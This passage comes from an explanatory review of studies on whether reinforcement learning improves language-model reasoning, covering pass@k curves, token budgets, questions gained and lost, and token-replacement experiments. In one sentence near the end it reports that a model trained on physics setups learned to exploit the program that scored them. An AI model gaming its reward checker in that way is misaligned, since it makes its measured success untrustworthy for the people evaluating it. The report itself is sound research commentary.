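| Take half the rollouts from the step-50 model | 0.161 | 0.211 |

Averaging the weights of the later layers raised coverage by 37 percent without lowering accuracy. The small rise in pass@1 could be chance. The method needs no extra training, and no extra computation when the model runs, but it does require an early checkpoint. Saving one when the model first follows the answer format reliably, which was at step 50 for this model, takes only disk space.

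Taking half the rollouts from the early model restored more solutions, but average accuracy fell because that model is much weaker. This is worthwhile only when a program can check the answers and pick out a correct one. Zhou and Li tested layer averaging on one small model and one game, so the best layers and proportions could well differ for another model. Neither method is likely to recover approaches the model had already stopped using by the early checkpoint.

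## How to judge what reinforcement learning added

A trained model can score higher than its starting model because it solves new problems, solves familiar ones more reliably, or finishes more answers before the token limit. All three raise pass@1 and are useful to someone who needs one good answer per question. But the starting model might also finish more answers if it had a larger token budget. If a program can check the answers, sampling the starting model several times might also match a gain in reliability.

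### Base models ahead at large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions at values of k up to 1,024. For mathematics, they mostly used the Qwen2.5 and Llama models that Zeng and colleagues had trained. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

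The trained models led at small k, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of rollouts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a test with many physics questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two stronger trained models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the 2024 AIME, but the base models still overtook them. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in questions about images, although most of the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

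They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 new problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

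On new problems, pass@1 rose mostly in the first 150 steps, and pass@256 fell mostly after that. The Countdown runs were similar, with coverage still falling after accuracy had levelled off.

Five other algorithms gave similar results, with pass@1 between 23.8 and 28.1 percent on new problems. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not restore its coverage. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128.

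The base model's lead at large k is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. On MATH-500, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model, and three of them did on the new olympiad problems. The clearest losses came from long training on one small set of problems.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text poorly, and found that the base model predicted the trained model's answers about as well as its own most typical ones.

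The perplexity result is weak evidence, because it covers only two problems and averages over every token. If the base model gives one crucial token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each of the others a probability of 1, the perplexity is 1.007, barely above the minimum of 1. Despite that low perplexity, the base model would write the answer only about once in 1,000 attempts.

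Pass@k at large k also can't distinguish a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts from one that solves it every time. Reinforcement learning made rare correct moves common on the hard chess puzzles, but this measure shows no gain there.

Distillation gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored clearly higher than its base model at every k, so it had learned to solve problems that the base model did not solve even with many attempts.

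### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would solve 64 percent of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Some of a base model's success at large k may therefore be luck.

Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME because the base model could occasionally guess the answer without reasoning. For each model, they then read the correct answers to the remaining problems it solved less than 5 percent of the time. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for five of six problems, and the trained model did for four of six. They left out a seventh problem for the base model because it was unclear.

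Such checks are easy to get wrong. In one of the two base-model answers that Yue and colleagues print as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out, so the model reaches the right answer, 73.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted a rollout as successful only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain of thought several times. Under ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with the version trained using DAPO, as in the earlier study. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024.

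The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and there was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model could already solve most of the easier problems properly or remembered them from pretraining. On programming problems, where passing the tests by luck is unlikely, a trained 7B model kept a higher pass@k than its starting model on most of the six test versions. That starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

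They also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose a share r of rollouts reasons correctly. Those rollouts reach the right answer at rate s, and the others reach it at rate u. The success rate is p = rs + (1 − r)u, so the average advantages, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, are

correct reasoning: s − p = (1 − r)(s − u)

wrong reasoning: u − p = −r(s − u).

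If r is 0.2, s is 0.9 and u is 0.1, these are +0.64 and −0.16. Correct reasoning becomes more common whenever it leads to the right answer more often than wrong reasoning does. The same rule applies to any trait of a rollout.

This process stops before it removes all bad reasoning, because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is right. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the fully learned training questions correctly nearly every time, but the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70 percent of the correct answers to a typical question.

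The stricter measure depends on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues checked by hand the cases where the judge rejected every correct answer to a problem, and agreed with it about the critical errors. But a judge may miss errors in the trained model's tidier text that it would catch in a base model's rambling. A fairer test would have people read the same number of answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them.

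### Questions gained and lost in longer training

Another objection is that the early experiments were too short and covered mostly mathematics. ProRL (May 2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for much longer and on more kinds of tasks. It reported that the trained model could solve tasks that the starting model failed even with many attempts.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on ProRL, compared ProRL and other trained models with their base models question by question. They recorded whether each model answered each question correctly at least once, usually in 1,024 to 8,192 attempts (256 for OLMo-2-1B). This let them count the questions that only the base model or only the trained model solved.

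| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| ProRL v2, other tasks | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B, all tasks | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| OLMo-2-1B, mathematics | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

ProRL v2 could no longer solve 175 questions, but it could solve 48 new ones, which made up about 2 percent of all the questions it solved. The gains were mostly outside mathematics, which partly supports the ProRL developers. An earlier ProRL version kept its lead at the largest k tested on three kinds of puzzle, including one in which the model colours a graph with 20 points.

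On other puzzles, the starting model caught up with ProRL or overtook it when both had more attempts. In a harder graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96 percent correctly with one attempt and the starting model 12 percent, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. In a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL rose from 28 percent with one attempt to 30 percent with 1,024, while the starting model rose from 4 to 40 percent.

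The AIME results at these sample sizes mean little unless someone checks the reasoning, because a model guessing at random 8,192 times per problem would almost certainly find the answer to all 30. More generally, a single success in thousands of attempts determines whether a question counts as lost or gained, so some of the changes are due to chance. But chance alone is unlikely to explain why losses outnumbered gains in every model.

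Wu and colleagues also compared DAPO with fine-tuning, using the same base model and set of problems. On Minerva, the DAPO model was more accurate with one attempt (41 percent versus 36), but the fine-tuned model solved more problems in 256 attempts (67 percent versus 55).

In a small study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K and found that coverage rose. Pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. The increase in pass@256 amounts to three of the 128 problems on which they measured it.

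Bangera and Gupta also planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at every checkpoint. They conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't change how the model reasons. But their first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so they couldn't see what changed before then. The model's reasoning could also have changed in many other ways while its ability to represent this one kind of error stayed constant.

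### Splitting a gain into finishing, reliability and reach

Studies of pass@k rarely separate wrong answers from unfinished ones. *What Outcome RL Buys* separates them for 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All the starting models had already learned to reason at length, so the results don't apply directly to raw base models. The tests were 300 physics problems, a harder set of 671, MATH-500 and 276 recent competition problems. Each model wrote eight answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6 and under several token limits.

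Let f be the share of answers that finish within the budget and r the share of finished answers that are right. Pass@1 is then f × r. With 0 for the starting model and 1 for the trained one, the change splits exactly into

finishing: F = (f₁ − f₀) × r₁

reliability: P = f₀ × (r₁ − r₀).

Suppose the starting model finishes 50 percent of its answers and gets 80 percent of those right, while the trained model finishes 80 percent and gets 85 percent of those right. Pass@1 rises from 0.40 to 0.68. If the change in finishing is weighted by the trained model's accuracy, finishing accounts for 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 of the gain and reliability for 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025. Weighting it by the starting model's accuracy instead gives 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 and 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the exact split is partly a matter of convention.

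The third part, reach, is meant to capture new problems. Let U be the problems for which the starting model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong, and U′ the same for the trained model. For n problems,

reach = (1/n) × (Σ_U p₁ − Σ_U′ p₀),

where p₁ and p₀ are the two models' success rates on each problem. The subtraction matters because either model can fail a problem eight times by bad luck. Finishing and reliability then leave out the problems in U, and reliability adds back what reach subtracts, so the three parts still sum to the total change.

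With budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in finishing made up 82 percent of the combined size of the changes in finishing and reliability. This share counts losses as well as gains, since some training made answers longer and more likely to run out of tokens. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning disappeared when the starting model had a larger budget. On problems where the trained model finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, its success rate was 0.68, while the starting model's rate rose from 0.44 at 4,000 tokens to 0.80 at 64,000.

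Reliability mattered more when each pair ran at the token limit from its own training. For 16 of the 20 trained models, the starting model already finished nearly all its answers at that limit. Those 16 gained an average of 3.2 points in physics from reliability and 0.2 from finishing more answers. The other four gained an average of 0.2 points from reliability and 7.8 from finishing more answers. Those four also finished harder problems than their starting models did, which made their reliability look worse. On problems that both the starting and trained models finished, reliability rose by 2.1 points.

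Some of the gain in reliability comes from differences in format. For 40 problems that the trained model got right more often, a language model looked for the step that separated right answers from wrong ones. In 12 cases, the only difference was in the form of the answer or the grading. In the other 28, the language model identified 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in the starting model's answers. The trained models more consistently used steps that the starting models could already produce.

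**Reach** was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. To see whether these gains were real, the study checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. For 121 of them, it first drew 56 more answers per problem from the starting model, which solved 87. Of the other 34, 22 were no longer solved by the trained model alone when both models tried again, nine had answers that differed only in form, and three held up. Two of the remaining 23 problems also held up, but the study had not resampled that group. Only five of the 144 problems were therefore likely to reflect new abilities.

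The strict definition of reach excludes problems where the starting model was never right but ran out of tokens at least once. Including them would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points. The main physics set also excludes problems that a different 8B model had never solved, which limits how much reach it could show. However, reach was also small on the harder, unfiltered set.

The study also tried to create new knowledge directly. It trained an 8B model with reinforcement learning on physics problems, and in separate runs supplied the physical setup of difficult ones, for example through a hint in the prompt or a teacher's full solution. On new problems, none of the four methods it could evaluate did clearly better than ordinary training. In the fifth, the model learned to exploit the program that scored its setups. Repeated practice on 60 hard problems raised the model's success rate on them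 from 0.10 to 0.28 but did not help with other hard problems. The runs lasted at most 60 updates, so they don't show what much longer training could teach.

### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

Comparing finished answers doesn't show which choices within them made the difference, so *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested this by changing how the base model writes. On average, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0 percent of 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, and the version trained with GRPO solved 19.3 percent, both with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

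The main method, RL-Replace, runs both models at every step and compares their most probable next tokens. If these differ, it uses the trained model's choice. Otherwise, the base model samples the next token as usual.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Fixed rule that inserts "Wait" | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| Power sampling at selected points | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| Forced opening "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
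| "Alright", then the base model's top token where the models differ | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| RL-Replace | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

RL-Replace took about 4 percent of its tokens from the trained model but recovered 90.5 percent of the gain in pass@1 (95 percent interval: 77 to 109 percent). Its answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own. The trained model therefore still chose about 250 tokens per answer, and each choice affected everything the base model wrote afterwards.

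Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" was enough on its own to recover 35 percent of the gain, which fits the earlier finding that an opening can bring out careful reasoning. Replacing later tokens with the trained model's choices added another 5.2 points. Most of that came from the choices themselves, since using the base model's own top token at the same places added only 1.5 points.

Words such as "Wait" don't explain the later gains. The trained model used "Wait" an average of 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting the word by fixed rules made the base model worse. One rule added it after certain formulas, whether or not anything needed checking. Another added it whenever it was among the five most likely tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. In 38 successful RL-Replace answers, about three quarters of the replacements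 were ordinary wording changes, and less than 3 percent were opening and pause words. Nobody has yet worked out which of the ordinary changes mattered.

#### Power sampling

Power sampling tests whether the base model only needs to favour its most likely answers more strongly. Karan and Du proposed this version in 2025. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, here 4, and rescales the results. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature does something similar one token at a time, but power sampling also accounts for how likely the possible continuations are. There are too many possible answers to list, so the method repeatedly rewrites part of one and decides at random whether to keep the change, favouring more likely text.

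On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4. With power sampling, the number of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell slightly, from 408 to 400. On the 2024 AIME, power sampling scored 9.6 percent, compared with 10.0 for ordinary sampling and 16.7 for always choosing the most likely token. On the 2025 AIME, it beat ordinary sampling by about 4 points and matched always choosing the most likely token.

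The method did especially badly on long answers. The share without a final answer rose from 12 to 22 percent, and more of them ended in repetition. Sharpening the base model's probabilities did not reproduce the effect of training in this test, but the test used one set of settings, and another version might work better.

#### Coverage with 256 attempts

For a separate comparison, the study drew 512 answers per problem from the base and trained models and 256 from RL-Replace.

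| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | RL-Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The base model caught up with the trained model at 256 attempts, much as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. RL-Replace's solve rate was about 6 percentage points higher than either model's. Its lead over the trained model has a 95 percent interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, but the interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero. Mixing complete answers from the two models solved only 61.5 percent, so the advantage came from combining the models within an answer.

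RL-Replace kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. On average, the base model began 16 answers in 15.6 different ways, RL-Replace in 9.7 and the trained model in 3.2. This suggests that training can both teach useful choices and reduce variety, and that the useful choices don't depend on the loss of variety. However, the comparison is by number of attempts, not computation, and RL-Replace runs two models for every token. It also checks only final answers, and random guessing would solve 23 percent of AIME problems in 256 attempts.

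### How many base rollouts match a trained one

Pass@k curves can also show how many attempts the base model needs to match the trained one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, looked for a general rule of the form

N_Base ≈ α N_RL^β,

where N_RL is the number of rollouts from the trained model and N_Base the number from the base model with the same pass@k. They also let the base model use other ways of sampling, such as different temperatures and tree search.

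If α is 4 and β is 0.6, one trained rollout is worth four base rollouts, but 16 trained rollouts are worth only about 21. The two models perform equally well at α^(1/(1−β)) = 32 rollouts, and the base model does better beyond that. A β below 1 therefore describes the crossover that Yue and colleagues found. If β were 1, the trained model would keep its fourfold advantage at every budget.

Sun and colleagues estimated the exponent β at 0.6 for MATH-500 and 1 for a science test and an instruction-following test. Their estimate for the AIME was 0, which would mean a fixed number of base rollouts matches any number of trained ones. They don't interpret this literally, and a β of 0.6 fitted the few AIME problems about as well.

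For Qwen2.5-7B, the rule predicted the trained model's scores on the four tests with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. With model-specific adjustments for seven models, the error was 4.4 points, and on four new tests it was 5.0. These errors are small, but a much simpler prediction was not measurably worse for Qwen2.5-7B. It used the answers the base model gives when it always picks the most likely token, and its error was 3.7 points. The rule covered at most 16 rollouts, and its error grew to 12.5 points on the AIME with budgets of up to 256.

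Counting directly is more reliable than using the rule. Interpolating between the pass@k values for Qwen3-4B on the 120 AIME problems gives these equivalents:

| Rollouts from the trained model | Base rollouts with the same pass@k | Base rollouts per trained rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 41 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 122 | 1.9 |
| 256 | 251 | 1.0 |

No single power law fits the whole table, though an exponent of about 0.77 connects the first and last rows. Under a power law, each fourfold increase in trained rollouts would multiply the base rollouts by the same factor, but here the factor falls from 3.8 to 2.1.

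This training saved at most about 70 percent of the rollouts for a user who can check answers automatically. For a user who needs one answer and can't check it, accuracy nearly doubled. Extra base rollouts would help that user only if the user had a good way to choose among them.

### Checking a claimed gain

1. **Start with the token budget.** Compare both models at the token limit used in training and again at the next larger budget. Report the share of answers that finished alongside pass@1, and use these figures to calculate F and P. If the gap closes when the starting model has more tokens, describe the gain as shorter answers. That can still be valuable where long answers take too much time or computation. Give the starting model its best prompt and opening too.

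2. **Draw the whole pass@k curve.** Sample at least 256 answers per problem from each model. Report where the curves cross and how many base rollouts match one trained rollout. Use some tests that are hard to guess, such as programming problems with thorough tests. For the others, calculate how often random answers would succeed at the largest k. If the curves don't cross, the trained model leads within the range tested, but it could still lose that lead at a larger k.

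3. **List the problems gained and lost.** Equal totals can hide large changes. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, both models solved 12 problems, but only ten were the same.

4. **Sample the newly solved problems again.** Use new answers from both models. If both models solve a problem 2 percent of the time, there is a 20 percent chance that the starting model fails all of its first 64 attempts while the trained model succeeds at least once. Do the same for the problems that only the starting model solved. If it solves a supposedly new problem in later attempts, training made success more frequent but did not make it possible.

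5. **Read the reasoning on the problems that remain.** Hide which model wrote each answer. First rule out lucky guesses, errors that cancel out and differences in answer format. Then find the step that made the solution work and look for it in the starting model's failed answers. If the step is there, the trained model has become better at carrying it through. If it is missing from many complete attempts, and the trained model uses it repeatedly on new problems of the same kind, there is good evidence that training added an ability the starting model lacked in practice.
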